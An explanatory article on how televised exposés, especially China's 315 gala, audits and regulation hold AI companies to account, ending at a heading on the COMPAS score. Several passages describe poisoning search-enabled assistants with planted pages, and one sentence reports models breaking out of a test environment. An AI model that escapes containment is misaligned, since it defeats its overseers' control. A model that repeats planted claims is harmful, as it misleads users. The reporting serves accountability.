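# Televised exposés and investigative journalism as a check on AI companies

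## What it means for publicity to enforce rules on AI

An exposé is a published or broadcast investigation that names a company or product and reveals conduct the company had not disclosed. Exposés of AI follow the same pattern as older ones about food, cars and banks. A reporter notices something wrong with a product, or hears of it from an insider, then gathers proof and publishes it. In China the most prominent venue is the 315 gala, a consumer rights programme that the state broadcaster CCTV airs live every 15 March. Elsewhere, newspapers and specialist newsrooms produce most exposés.

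Reporters cannot fine a company or order it to change its software, so publicity enforces a rule only indirectly, by making a breach so damaging that companies would rather follow the rule. The rule may be a law, a promise in the company's own policy, or something customers take for granted. Whether this makes AI companies and their products behave better is an empirical question, and a fair answer has to compare publicity with the two official instruments that have the same aim, formal audits and regulation.

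### Exposure, audit and regulation

A journalist chooses the target and usually starts with the access that any customer has. The standard tool is the black-box test, in which the tester feeds a system chosen inputs and records its outputs without seeing its code or data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on the evidence that auditors need, argues that an informative audit requires at least this access, partly because it lets a tester easily query an AI system many times and see how it would behave in practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits require more. Black-box access is often enough for an exposé, since one reproducible failure makes a story. To show why the failure happened or whether the company knew, a reporter needs documents, insiders or undercover work.

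Third parties impose the penalty for exposure. Customers leave, investors sell, and staff and partners grow wary. The value the company loses this way, apart from fines and damages, is its reputational loss. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, by Armour, Mayer and Polo, puts this loss at nearly nine times the fine for penalized British firms, but only where the misconduct harmed customers or investors.

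A formal audit is an examination against stated criteria by an appointed auditor, usually because a law or contract requires one. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the Union must pay for an audit at least once a year, according to EUR-Lex's summary of the Act. The company selects the auditor and must give it full access to data, personnel and systems. The auditor reaches a positive, positive "with comments" or negative conclusion on each obligation, and the company must publish the report. The auditor cannot fine anyone, but the European Commission, the Union's executive, can use the findings in its own supervision.

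Who pays the auditor matters for the comparison with journalism. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" more broadly, for any independent assessment of a specific system that aims at accountability, and its survey of the field includes journalism. It classes auditors as internal if they have a contract with the company under examination, so the auditors that the Digital Services Act describes as independent count as internal. External auditors have no such contract and are free to choose their targets, but they struggle to get information, and companies can retaliate or attack their methods once the results are out.

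Regulators have the strongest formal powers. The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office authority over general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model through its programming interface or other means, including its source code, and allows the Commission to appoint outside experts to do so. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's substantive rules or for refusing access to a model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% would exceed 9 billion euros for Alphabet, Google's parent. The office can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

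A regulator needs staff and information to use those powers, and even one with the right to read source code can depend on others to tell it where to look. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the evaluation unit just before the powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

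### Two things called AI behavior

"AI behavior" can mean what a product outputs, such as a chatbot's recommendation of a worthless blood pressure monitor. It can also mean what a company does with AI, such as a retailer using cameras to analyze shoppers' faces without telling them, even if the software reads every face correctly.

The distinction affects how hard a problem is to prove and how hard it is to fix. A reporter can document a bad output from an ordinary account, but proving hidden conduct usually takes a witness, a contract or a look at the equipment. Hidden conduct is easier to stop, however. The retailer can switch off the cameras tomorrow, while the chatbot's maker cannot make the answers right just by deciding to, because they vary from one run to the next and depend partly on material that outsiders wrote.

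### How an assistant builds an answer from web pages

A language model without a search tool answers from what it retained in training. An assistant that searches the web also uses the text it finds, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) divides this process into retrieving pages, extracting their text and generating the answer. Before retrieving pages, the assistant rewrites the user's question into search queries. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded these steps in ChatGPT's web version and found that the fast "Instant" settings mostly searched once, while a slower "Thinking" setting issued about twelve increasingly narrow queries over three rounds.

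*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) tested how a small ChatGPT model selects sources by replaying 651 consumer questions about US home internet. For each question, the model wrote about four search queries, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. All 22,315 links it cited came from its own search results. A page therefore has to appear in those results before it can be cited, and an industry has grown up around getting pages there. Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means shaping online content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite and recommend it. Chinese media call it AI poisoning when the content is false and meant to distort the answers.

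Little-known products are the easiest to promote this way. Chen and Koudas studied small business-software vendors about which the model behind ChatGPT had little information. The odds that an answer named a vendor were about 40 times as high when a cited third-party page named it. For the big internet providers, they were about four times as high. These are associations, but the direction makes sense because a model with no stored information about a vendor has little to rely on except the retrieved pages. By that logic, an invented product should also be easy to promote.

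A chatbot can also name a brand it learned about in training, without relying on a search result. In the home internet data, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the user had not named were not supported by any cited page. Removing a planted page from the search results corrects only the answers that rely on that page, so a false claim that the model absorbed in training has to be corrected another way.

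### The five steps of exposure

For an exposé to change anything, five things have to happen in order.

The first stage is *detection*, in which somebody notices the fault and gathers enough evidence to prove it. In *publication*, an outlet names the company, which requires an editor willing to run the story and, in some countries, an official willing to allow it. *Cost* is what the company then loses in sales, share value, staff, contracts or legal penalties. *Response* is what the company does about it, from issuing a press statement to rebuilding the product. *Persistence* is whether the response lasts after attention has moved on.

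The sequence can stop at any point. A reporter may prove a fault that no outlet prints, or a broadcast may reach millions of people who have no rival product to switch to. Birhane and colleagues divide audits into four stages: discovering a harm, setting a standard, measuring performance and communicating the result. Their last stage corresponds to publication, which is only the second step in the sequence here, and much of the work they surveyed went no further. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism and other fields, and concluded that only a subset of audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

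### Cosmetic and durable change

Companies often respond to bad press, but the quality of the response is harder to judge. A change is cosmetic if it stops the published example or rewords a policy while similar cases still fail. Suppose a television programme shows an assistant recommending a fictitious wristband. If the company blocks the wristband's name and the assistant then recommends a fictitious air purifier, the change is cosmetic. A durable change still works a year or more later on examples the exposé did not publish.

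Telling a cosmetic fix from a durable one requires repeating the published test later to see whether the fault is still there. Repeating only the published example is almost useless, because the company is sure to have fixed that case. The retest has to include new examples of the same fault, and some of the testing has to happen at least a year after publication. A fix that handles new examples after two weeks is more than cosmetic, but it is too early to call it durable.

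Search assistants are also hard to retest because the pages they find can vary from run to run. Jiang and colleagues put each of 80 questions to ChatGPT 20 times under two of the settings they studied. Between 41% and 45% of the candidate pages appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and fewer than a tenth appeared in at least 14. One clean answer in a retest may therefore mean only that the bad page did not appear that time. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, a tester who asks 20 times still has a 12% chance of missing it ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$), and needs 29 independent runs to bring that chance below 5%.

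Changes over time also make retests hard to interpret. Chen and Koudas compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website in separate two-week windows. Windows two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation, and windows ten weeks apart only 14%. A planted page may therefore drop out of the answers even if the company has done nothing. To show that an assistant now resists planted content, a tester has to plant new content and know how often the same kind of page worked before the exposé. Retesting conduct inside a company requires another visit, document or witness, because queries can't reveal, for example, whether a retailer has deleted its store of face data.

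### When the threat of exposure deters

Everything so far concerns a company that reporters have already caught. Publicity would do far more good if the prospect of it kept other companies from misbehaving in the first place. The standard account of deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offender as someone who weighs what an offence brings against the probability and size of the punishment. A company faces several possible punishers, so the condition needs a sum. The threat deters when

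$$G < \sum_i p_i c_i,$$

where $G$ is the company's gain from the conduct, $p_i$ is the probability that it gets caught by route $i$, and $c_i$ is what getting caught that way costs.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a company stands to gain 10 million from a practice it would not want made public. The regulator catches such companies with probability 0.2 and fines them 5 million, an expected cost of 1 million. The press exposes them with probability 0.05, and exposure costs 100 million in lost business, an expected cost of 5 million. The total expected cost is 6 million, which is less than the gain, so the company can still expect to profit from the practice.

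If the regulator also fines offenders 100 million when the press exposes them, exposure costs 200 million. Its expected cost doubles to 10 million, and the total expected cost of 11 million is enough to deter violations, even though the regulator is no better at finding offenders itself. Without that added fine, and with everything else unchanged, the press would have to expose more than 9% of offenders instead of 5%, or cause losses above 180 million. A regulator acting on its own discoveries could also deter violations by raising its ordinary fine from 5 million to more than 25 million.

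Actual probabilities of detection are hard to find. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies come to light. At that rate, the loss from getting caught must be more than three times the gain to deter misconduct. Where it is not, they write, shareholders may come to regard penalties as a "cost of doing business."

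The formula also assumes that the 100 million in lost value does not already include investors' fear of the fine. If it does, the formula counts that loss twice. It also treats a 5% risk of losing 100 million as equal to a certain loss of 5 million, which holds only for a company that is indifferent to risk. Becker noted that in American data on serious crimes, the likelihood of punishment usually had more effect than its severity, which he interpreted as a preference for risk among offenders. Felony statistics cannot show whether executives share that preference, but if they do, a rare and ruinous scandal deters them less than its expected cost suggests.

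The manager who makes a decision may also escape the penalty for it. In Admati and colleagues' model, shareholders who profit from misconduct can offset a manager's personal fine by rewriting the manager's contract, for instance to include a larger stake in the company or insurance. Protecting a manager from the effects of being named in a headline is probably harder.

Finally, many AI faults are unintended. No one at the company that makes an assistant chooses to have it repeat a false claim from a planted page. But the company saves money by not looking for the problem, and publicity gives it a reason to look if the expected loss from exposure is larger than that saving. If filtering out planted pages would work and cost 2 million, an expected loss of 5 million from exposure is reason enough to pay for it, regardless of who wrote the pages.

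## How China's 315 gala works

Every year on 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day, CCTV broadcasts a two-hour prime-time show that mixes undercover reports with song and dance and names the firms it has caught. Companies in China therefore know when they are most likely to be exposed. The show first aired in 1991, according to Yicai Global's *China's 315 Consumer Rights TV Show Exposes Many Major Firms' Violations* (2019).

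The World of Chinese, an English-language magazine, lists the China Consumers' Association as a co-producer of CCTV's gala, along with more than a dozen government bodies that include the Supreme People's Court, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Commerce. Because the bodies that can fine a company, seal its warehouse or arrest its managers help make the programme, it is hard to tell from the gala how well publicity works on its own. A company that changes its practices afterwards may be afraid of the viewers, the inspectors or both.

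### From October to the broadcast

Work on an edition starts about five months ahead. In Reuters' *Global brands brace for impact ahead of China's dreaded consumer day show* (2018), a person close to the programme said that reporting teams went undercover around October. Everyone who joined had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to keep the targets' names from leaking. Some segments take much less time. One 2025 report, on a firm that resold defective sanitary pads and nappies, began with a tip-off early that year, according to Wisers' *315全媒体舆情报告* (2025), a media-monitoring company's review of the coverage. Another 2025 report, on shrimp that processors had bulked up with water-retaining phosphates, began with a complaint to the gala.

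There are far too many complaints for them alone to explain the choice of targets. *Regulators cracking down on violators of consumer rights* (Cheng, 2025) reports that China's market regulator handled 39.24 million complaints and reports in 2024. Wisers' counts for the eight editions from 2018 to 2025 total 74 cases, or about nine a year. Internet businesses, food and drink, and vehicles came up most often, and about one case in six concerned information security. A typical company therefore has a tiny chance of appearing on the programme, and the damage from appearing would have to be enormous to deter it. A market leader in a trade that already draws complaints is more likely to appear, which may be why the big brands are the ones that prepare.

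CCTV sends out reporters posing as consumers and carrying hidden cameras, according to Sixth Tone's *CCTV Scaremongering No Match for Millennial Consumers* (2017). For the 2021 edition, a reporter joined a chat group on the messaging app QQ and paid 7 yuan, about a dollar, for a job seeker's résumé from the recruitment site Zhaopin. In the 2025 footage, a manager at a robocall company, unaware of being filmed, demonstrates the product and boasts of signing dozens of clients a month.

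Companies know when the programme will air but not whether it will feature them. Many start taking precautions half a year in advance, Reuters' insider said, and some hand out free gifts around the day to limit the damage. A marketing manager at a Shanghai communications firm told Jourdan and Cai, in *In China, brands scramble ahead of "315" consumer day show*, that the first three days were the "golden period" for a response. These preparations show that companies take the gala seriously, but not that they behave better because of it, since a company can prepare an apology without changing its product.

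### The night of the broadcast

The 2025 gala aired on a Saturday. Its nine segments covered sanitary products, disposable underwear, shrimp, online lending, appliance repair, robocalls, data harvesting, prize draws on payment screens and electrical cable. China Electronics News (2025) gives the starting time. Global Times' *Market regulators, law enforcement take swift action against businesses violating consumer rights* (2025) and Zhu's *AI-powered scam calls exposed* describe the first official actions. Wisers recorded the times of some company statements to the minute.

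| Time | Who | Action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March, 20:00 | CCTV | Begins the broadcast | China Electronics News |
| 21:35 | Woodpecker, a home repair platform | Announces a team to investigate the complaints | Wisers |
| Late evening | Shanghai market regulators | Raid the offices of Zhiyouqing, a robocall company | Zhu |
| Late evening | State Administration for Market Regulation | Announces that local inspectors have gone in | Global Times |
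| 23:57 | Woodpecker | Promises a daily progress statement until it has solved every problem | Wisers |
| 16 March, early hours | Duiba, whose subsidiary ran prize draws | Apologises | Wisers |
| Early morning | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Announces robocall investigations in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and elsewhere | Global Times |
| 16 March | Chongqing market regulator | Reports sending more than 80 officers into Woodpecker's headquarters and branches | Wisers |

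Local governments moved just as fast elsewhere. Officials in Jining sealed the sanitary pad reseller and detained the people responsible. A district government in Chengdu ordered the lending platform Jiedaibao to suspend operations. The national market regulator said it had carried out overnight inspections in nine provinces and regions. Instead of apologising, the cotton goods brand Purcotton said it had no connection to the firms in the underwear segment, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms to Take Steps to Handle Issues Exposed*. Woodpecker's late-night promise drew some scorn online, partly because the company had now apologised at 315 two years running, a fact noted in a trending hashtag.

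The 2026 edition followed the same course. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches*, lists segments including ones on chicken feet bleached with hydrogen peroxide, clinics injecting unlicensed "exosomes", sham treatments to make teenagers taller, and AI models that marketers had "poisoned". By the next day, Chengdu had ordered three firms (Shu Fu Xiang, Ming Yang and Jiebosai'er) to suspend operations. Tianjin's drug, health, police and market authorities had acted jointly overnight against Haolin, a biotechnology company. In Shanghai, market regulators, police and transport officials had gone to inspect HelloRide, which CCTV accused of renting out e-bikes that did not meet safety standards.

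Agencies that help produce the programme probably sometimes know its contents before it airs. Eighty officers would be hard to assemble on a Sunday without notice. But the history of Chinese television exposés shows that local officials have strong reasons to act quickly even without a warning. A raid is only the start of enforcement. In both years, the market regulator promised to publish the results of its investigations. Those results attract much less attention than the raids, but they would show whether the companies had to change anything.

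### Why a one-party state permits it

The Party calls the critical reporting it permits and directs "supervision by public opinion" (*yulun jiandu*). *Watchdog or Demagogue?* (Liebman, 2005) traces its history. A Party decision of 1950 told newspapers to criticise official errors. Party head Zhao Ziyang endorsed the practice in 1987, and a wave of stories about negligent and corrupt officials followed. Some leaders blamed aggressive media for inciting the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and investigative reporting declined before recovering during the 1990s. The gala began at this cautious time, so a programme about shoddy goods was probably among the safest forms of criticism available, though that is an inference from the date.

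Liebman's main television example is *Focus*, a nightly CCTV programme launched in 1994. It covered the case of Sui Xiang, who lost both arms at age seven to a transformer that the electricity bureau had put on her family's vegetable patch. Nine years of complaints and lawsuits got her nothing. *Focus* broadcast her story on 25 March 1998, and the next day a court awarded her 1.16 million yuan, then the largest award for bodily harm in Chinese history. But the Supreme People's Court had apparently already told the lower court to settle the matter, and Liebman thinks the programme and the judgment may have been coordinated.

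Observers told him that 99% of critical reports on *Focus* had the desired effect, often because the provincial Party committee held an emergency meeting the same night. He thought the figure couldn't be verified but that the programme had substantial influence. Much of that influence came from CCTV's rank. National leaders watched *Focus* and sent written orders to fix what they had seen, whereas officials could ignore a commercial newspaper because they assumed only ordinary people read it. A city regulator who raids a factory at midnight after the gala is likewise showing superiors in Beijing that the city has responded. The format depends on senior officials watching as well as the public, so a foreign broadcaster couldn't get the same results by copying it.

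*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) uses a formal model to explain why the leadership would want this. A central government can't easily see what its lower officials are doing, but reporters can find out, so some investigative journalism improves government and helps the regime keep power. The same reports may also reveal how widespread discontent is, and people who had thought they were alone in their anger may then act together. Under some conditions, the regime does best by allowing reports on lower officials and adjusting the amount to the level of social tension. It then gets many of the benefits of a free press without the risk of being overthrown.

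Repnikova (2017) used a different method and reached a compatible conclusion in *Media Politics in China*. She drew on 120 interviews with journalists, officials and media experts, mostly about China and some about Russia. She calls the relationship between critical journalists and central officials "guarded improvisation". Both want better government, and local officials are often their common target. The limits on reporting stay vague, so reporters can test them and the state can tighten them. The journalists she studied worked mostly for commercial outlets, whereas the gala leaves less room for improvisation because ministries are among its producers.

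In a survey experiment on the limits of permitted criticism, Shao (2018) presented about 60 media professionals with hypothetical examples. They tended to tolerate complaints about the government's performance and to block challenges to the Party's leading role, and a piece that combined the two was far more likely to be censored. The sample is small, but the pattern fits what the gala airs on 15 March.

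These accounts mostly concern criticism of officials, whereas the gala targets companies. That makes the programme even safer for the leadership, though not entirely safe, because viewers ask why nobody stopped the company earlier. In one comment that Wisers collected in 2025, the writer complained that the authorities investigate only after a scandal breaks and asked what they had been doing before. That anger falls on local regulators, and if Repnikova is right, the central government does not much mind.

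### Foreign brands, powerful firms and bribes

The oldest complaint about the gala is that it singles out foreign companies. The Associated Press reported that it often highlights complaints against foreign brands (ClickOnDetroit, 2021). Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologised in 2013 after CCTV criticised the company's repair service. Wong (2015), in *CCTV, China's Propaganda Tool, Finds Itself at Center of Antigraft Drive*, wrote that the network's investigative programmes had "smeared" foreign companies like Apple. In 2015 CCTV targeted Jaguar Land Rover and dealers for Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen.

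The record since then is more mixed. CCTV targeted no major international firm in 2016, and TechNode (2019) noted that in 2019 it named only smaller domestic brands for the first time in years. South Korean companies had reason to be nervous in 2017, because Beijing was angry about an American missile defence system on Korean soil, but no Korean firm appears on The World of Chinese's list of that year's targets. Most of the firms in the 2025 and 2026 segments were Chinese. Counting names can't show whether CCTV is biased against foreign firms, because foreign brands are well known and make better television, so a producer without any political motive might still overselect them. Showing bias would require comparing how CCTV treats foreign and Chinese firms with similar faults.

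Accuracy may be a more serious problem than nationality. In 2017 CCTV said that the Japanese retailer Muji sold food from an area of Tokyo with high radiation readings. Fortune (2017) reported that Muji's owner denied selling anything from the banned areas. The company said CCTV had mistaken its registered address for the place of production. Domestic firms face the same risk. In 2019 CCTV accused the marketing company Behe of making robot spam calls, and three days later Yicai Global reported that the authorities had found no evidence of this. An auditor would normally have asked the company to respond to the finding before publishing it. Secrecy before the broadcast prevents leaks but makes that kind of checking difficult.

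Critics also suspect CCTV of sparing powerful Chinese firms. The business site Huxiu noted that the 2021 gala left out a company it expected to face more pressure from consumers and the media, TechNode (2021) reported. But *Tech companies hit hard in this year's 315 Gala* (The China Project, 2021) lists apps backed by Alibaba and Tencent among that year's targets. State ownership does not guarantee protection either. The business school CKGSB recalled that CCTV had criticised China Telecom for spam messages, and in 2015 CCTV accused China Mobile and another state carrier of letting scammers access phone numbers.

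In 2021 CCTV attacked shops for identifying customers' faces but did not mention the government's own cameras, as CNN pointed out in *China is raising the alarm over corporate surveillance*, a story republished by KEYT. China had 349 million surveillance cameras in 2018, according to the research firm IHS Markit. The omission fits Shao's finding better than any theory about favoured companies. It leaves a large gap in the oversight of AI, because no rating agency, rival channel or opposition party is likely to make a programme about the state's surveillance.

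The remaining objection is that companies can pay to avoid exposure. In 2014 prosecutors detained Guo Zhenxi, the director of CCTV's finance channel, and a producer, Tian Liwu, on suspicion of taking bribes, as Wan reported in *Top prosecutor alleges that CCTV official took bribes*. Guo had run both the channel and the network's advertising department from 2005 to 2009, but SHINE's *CCTV pair questioned over claims of bribery* gives the period as more than eight years. A former CCTV producer, Wang Qinglei, told Wong that everyone at the network knew the arrangement was "illogical and unreasonable". An executive who sells airtime to companies and also controls the reporting on them can shield them from exposure or threaten them with it.

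Wan, Wong and SHINE describe allegations, and none of them connects Guo's case to the gala, so his detention does not prove that anyone paid to stay off the programme. Chinese courts have convicted other people of using negative stories to extort companies. DW's *Chinese court convicts media head of extortion* (2015) reports that Shen Hao, former head of the newspaper group 21st Century Media, got four years in prison in a case about threatening businesses with such stories. A consumer-news blogger called Kou received more than ten years for extorting over 700,000 yuan from companies with invented stories, according to China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese journalism.

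The deterrence formula shows why this market exists. If the hypothetical company with a 5% chance of press exposure, at a cost of 100 million, is indifferent to risk, it will pay up to 5 million for a guarantee of silence. If it then learns that a crew has filmed inside its factory and that the segment is nearly certain to run, it will pay almost 100 million. The advance list of names is therefore worth more when the exposés are more damaging. Keeping the list secret makes the gala unfair to the accused, but it also protects the gala from being sold. A successful bribe removes the deterrent completely, because the company pays less than the penalty and continues the practice.

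### Cameras that recognised shoppers

On 15 March 2021 CCTV reported that shops were using face recognition on visitors. At least 20 businesses did so, according to Sixth Tone's *Data Security Takes Center Stage at Consumer Rights Gala*. The best known was Kohler, the American maker of bathroom fittings, and the others included a BMW dealership and a Max Mara shop. Without visitors' consent, cameras captured their faces and the system gave each face an ID, which let it match a person's visits to the same branch or different ones. According to Wang (2021), in *Consumer gala exposes privacy violators*, the system also estimated age, gender and mood, and the supplier advertised it for "precision marketing".

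CCTV's segment publicised a breach of a clear, existing rule. China's first civil code, in force since January of that year, treated face scans as personal information and barred their commercial use without the person's express permission. Few shops seem to have adjusted to the law by the time the segment aired.

Kohler apologised on the Tuesday and said it had told its stores to remove the cameras overnight, or switch off any they could not remove at once. The BMW dealer removed its cameras and Max Mara suspended the use of its own. By Wednesday prosecutors had announced an investigation of Ovopark, which had supplied Kohler, and regulators in Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai had promised inquiries.

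In their apologies, the companies admitted less than the removal of their cameras suggests. Kohler said that it used the cameras only to count arrivals and denied storing or analysing any data, and Max Mara said much the same. If this was true, CCTV had misdescribed the system. Otherwise, the companies had removed the cameras without having to explain what had happened to the facial data already stored. Viewers couldn't tell which was the case, but an inspector with access to the servers could have found out.

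New rules came soon afterwards. The Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation on face recognition in July 2021, and the Personal Information Protection Law took effect that November. The gala can't have started the legislative process, because the legislature had published a first draft of the law in October 2020, five months before the broadcast, but the segment may have added urgency or public support.

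It is harder to tell whether the shops have stayed within the rules. None of the nine segments in 2025 concerned cameras in shops, which is mildly encouraging. But the gala's producers look for new scandals and have no programme for retesting old ones, so a subject can drop out of the show because companies fixed the problem or because the producers moved on. By the end of 2021, shops also had new legal reasons to comply, so it is impossible to tell how much of any lasting change came from the broadcast.

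### Robocalls in 2019 and again in 2025

AI robocalls are a better test of whether the gala's effects last, because CCTV covered them again later. The 2019 gala showed robots making marketing calls. It also showed "probe boxes", small devices hidden in shopping centres and office buildings that collected phone numbers from passing handsets with their wireless connection switched on. CCTV linked the boxes to Samoyed, an online finance company, and the calls to Behe. In statements that week, Samoyed promised a thorough investigation, while Behe said that the product belonged to Tianjin Behe, in which it was only an investor. Behe's shareholders, including the speech technology firm iFlytek, which held 3.7%, said that they had no part in running Behe.

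Six years later the gala showed much the same business at a larger scale. China Electronics News describes how the business works. One set of companies sells software that harvests the phone numbers of likely customers, for example from people who comment on short videos. Virtual operators, which resell capacity on the big carriers' networks, supply numbers that require neither a SIM card nor proof of identity. The calling company provides the robot, which speaks with recordings of real people and runs day and night. Zhu reported that Zhiyouqing's robots picked their replies by keyword and changed tactics when a person sounded uninterested. The company had more than 5,000 clients.

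A calling robot costs about 10,000 yuan a year and makes more than a thousand calls a day. At 1,000 calls a day, each call costs less than 0.03 yuan before line charges. If one call in ten thousand leads to a sale, the robot adds less than 300 yuan to the cost of that sale, which a dental clinic or a gym can easily afford. Public shaming does little to hurt a business like this, because its clients are other companies that want the calls, and the people it annoys were never going to be its customers.

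The trade had come back by 2025, apparently with different firms. The companies in that year's segment included Zhiyouqing, Feige and Lvxin, none of which appears in Yicai Global's account of the 2019 exposé. Zhiyouqing could not have appeared in 2019, because it was founded in September 2021, two and a half years after that broadcast, with a registered capital of 1 million yuan (about $139,000). The 2019 exposé may have changed how the firms it named behaved, but a new firm with little money and no reputation had almost nothing to fear from a scandal that had hit another company.

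Government enforcement also failed to last. When the 2019 segment aired, the government was already eight months into a national campaign against nuisance calls, which ran from July 2018 to the end of 2019. Under the plan set out in the Suzhou government's *综合整治骚扰电话专项行动方案* (2019), carriers had to check who was behind each line, write penalties for nuisance calls into their contracts and vet users of numbers beginning with 95, 96 and 400. By 2025 the callers were using virtual operators' numbers, which began with 16 and 17. They seem to have moved to the numbers that carriers checked least, although they may have been using them all along. Wisers, quoting CCTV's finance channel, dates the first exposure of nuisance calls to 2022. The 2019 broadcast was earlier, but if there was also a segment in 2022, CCTV had shown the problem at least three times.

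In 2025 the industry ministry targeted the suppliers, telling carriers to shut the lines involved and online platforms to remove illegal calling software from sale. Guangdong's telecom regulator had Feige's number service cut off. This is a more promising remedy than an apology from one caller, because new companies need lines too. The 2018 plan had included similar demands on the carriers. Some viewers thought the carriers had been treated too leniently, and one comment that Wisers collected compared them to a thief who shouts "stop thief".

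Established firms also face repeat accusations. Woodpecker apologized for the second time in two years. Customers complained in 2011 that Nike's Hyperdunk basketball shoe lacked the advertised air cushions, and CCTV accused Nike of the same fault in 2017. These cases drew notice because the fault returned, so they can't be used to estimate how often firms relapse, but they show that a famous name and a public apology are not enough to prevent it.

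A smaller case from the same month suggests that a company can draw publicity faster than it corrects the problem. Shortly before the 2025 gala, CCTV named another AI calling company, Xiaoke, in a separate report. OECD's *CCTV Exposes AI-Powered Harassment Call Scandal* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects the Chinese headlines. On 16 March the company was promising a full review of its automated calling business. Two days later the news site Sina reported in a headline that Xiaoke was still advertising for AI call sales staff. The advertisement may have been an old one that nobody had taken down.

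## How reporters investigate algorithms

CCTV's hidden cameras work well for recording a salesman's boasts to a client, but they are less useful for investigating a score or ranking, which a computer can produce without anyone speaking. In the early 2010s, a few American newsrooms began using other methods to investigate software. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who coined the term "algorithmic accountability", described these methods in Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014).

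He advised reporters to look for an algorithm that breaks an expectation, such as one set by the law, the company's own promises or the way a rival's product behaves. The evidence can come from tests of the product, leaked documents, people who worked on it, or records that a public body must release by law. Good investigations usually combine several of these.

### Tests from the outside

Google and Bing had both said they filtered pornography out of autocomplete, the feature that finishes a query as the user types. Diakopoulos entered 110 sex-related words into both search engines, noted which ones produced no suggestions, and repeated the test with "child" in front of each word. Some of the suggestions led to child pornography. The conditions were unusually good for a black-box test because the companies had published a rule, their systems accepted automated queries, and a single breach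 was serious enough to report.

The Wall Street Journal tested whether online shops charged customers different prices by simulating shoppers in different places, with different browsers and browsing histories. At Staples, the office supplier, a shopper's distance from a rival's store explained about 90% of the pricing pattern.

Neither test needed the company's permission, which is the method's main attraction. But reporters can easily guess wrong about why a system produced its outputs. During the 2012 presidential campaign, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, collected thousands of the Obama campaign's emails from recipients and surveyed them about themselves. In one instance, it reported that the campaign was targeting people by age. After the election, its editors found out that the campaign had instead used donation history, which correlated with age.

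Testing with a single account is also unreliable when a product treats each user differently. The German group AlgorithmWatch recruited more than 4,000 people, whose browsers sent it almost 6 million Google search results, as Diakopoulos recounts in *The Algorithms Beat*. A project like this takes far more organising than a test by one reporter.

Now that some AI assistants can search the web, reporters can run a new kind of test in which they control both the question and a page the assistant reads. A BBC reporter did this in 2026, using a page with a false claim about hot dogs. Anyone with a website and a chatbot account can run this kind of test.

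### Leaked documents and insiders

Leaked documents can contradict an official account. The office of the US director of national intelligence reported, under a disclosure law, that it had not used or developed any data mining in 2012. Documents about the National Security Agency, which the director oversees, conflicted with that report when Edward Snowden leaked them in 2013. A black-box test could not have revealed the conflict, because the public had no way to query the agency's systems.

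A leak requires little of the newsroom, but the source may lose a job or be prosecuted. The reporter sees only what the source could copy and can't easily tell what is missing. A leaked memo can also be out of date. If engineers warned of a fault in March and fixed it in May, a June story that relies on the memo alone will be wrong about the current product.

Insiders who designed an algorithm can answer follow-up questions about what they were trying to achieve, which business rules they built in and what has changed since. But they have to be willing to talk, and nobody inside the Obama campaign was, so ProPublica had to guess at the campaign's methods. Insiders may also bear a grudge, or know one team's work well and the rest only by rumour.

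Undercover filming records insiders who don't know they are talking to a reporter. It is least reliable when the reporter poses as a customer, because people exaggerate in sales pitches. The manager in the 2025 gala's robocall footage was trying to sell the product, so the demonstration of the robot is better evidence than the boast about how many clients were signing up.

### Records that the law opens

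Freedom of information laws let reporters demand documents from public bodies, including data from software those bodies have bought. News organisations used New York's law to obtain some of the city's teachers' scores from a statistical model meant to isolate a teacher's contribution to pupils' learning. The correlation between the scores the same teacher got with different pupils or classes was only 24%, which suggests that much of each score was noise.

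In that case the reporters had the model's outputs but not its inputs, which Diakopoulos considered the most common situation in data journalism. An agency may refuse to release the formula because the federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, including those in commercial software the government runs. Agencies also differ widely in how they answer requests about algorithms.

The larger gap is that these laws apply only to governments. A reporter can use them to ask a sheriff for the scores a vendor's software produced, but can request a chatbot company's internal test results only if a public body has a copy.

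### ProPublica and the COMPAS score

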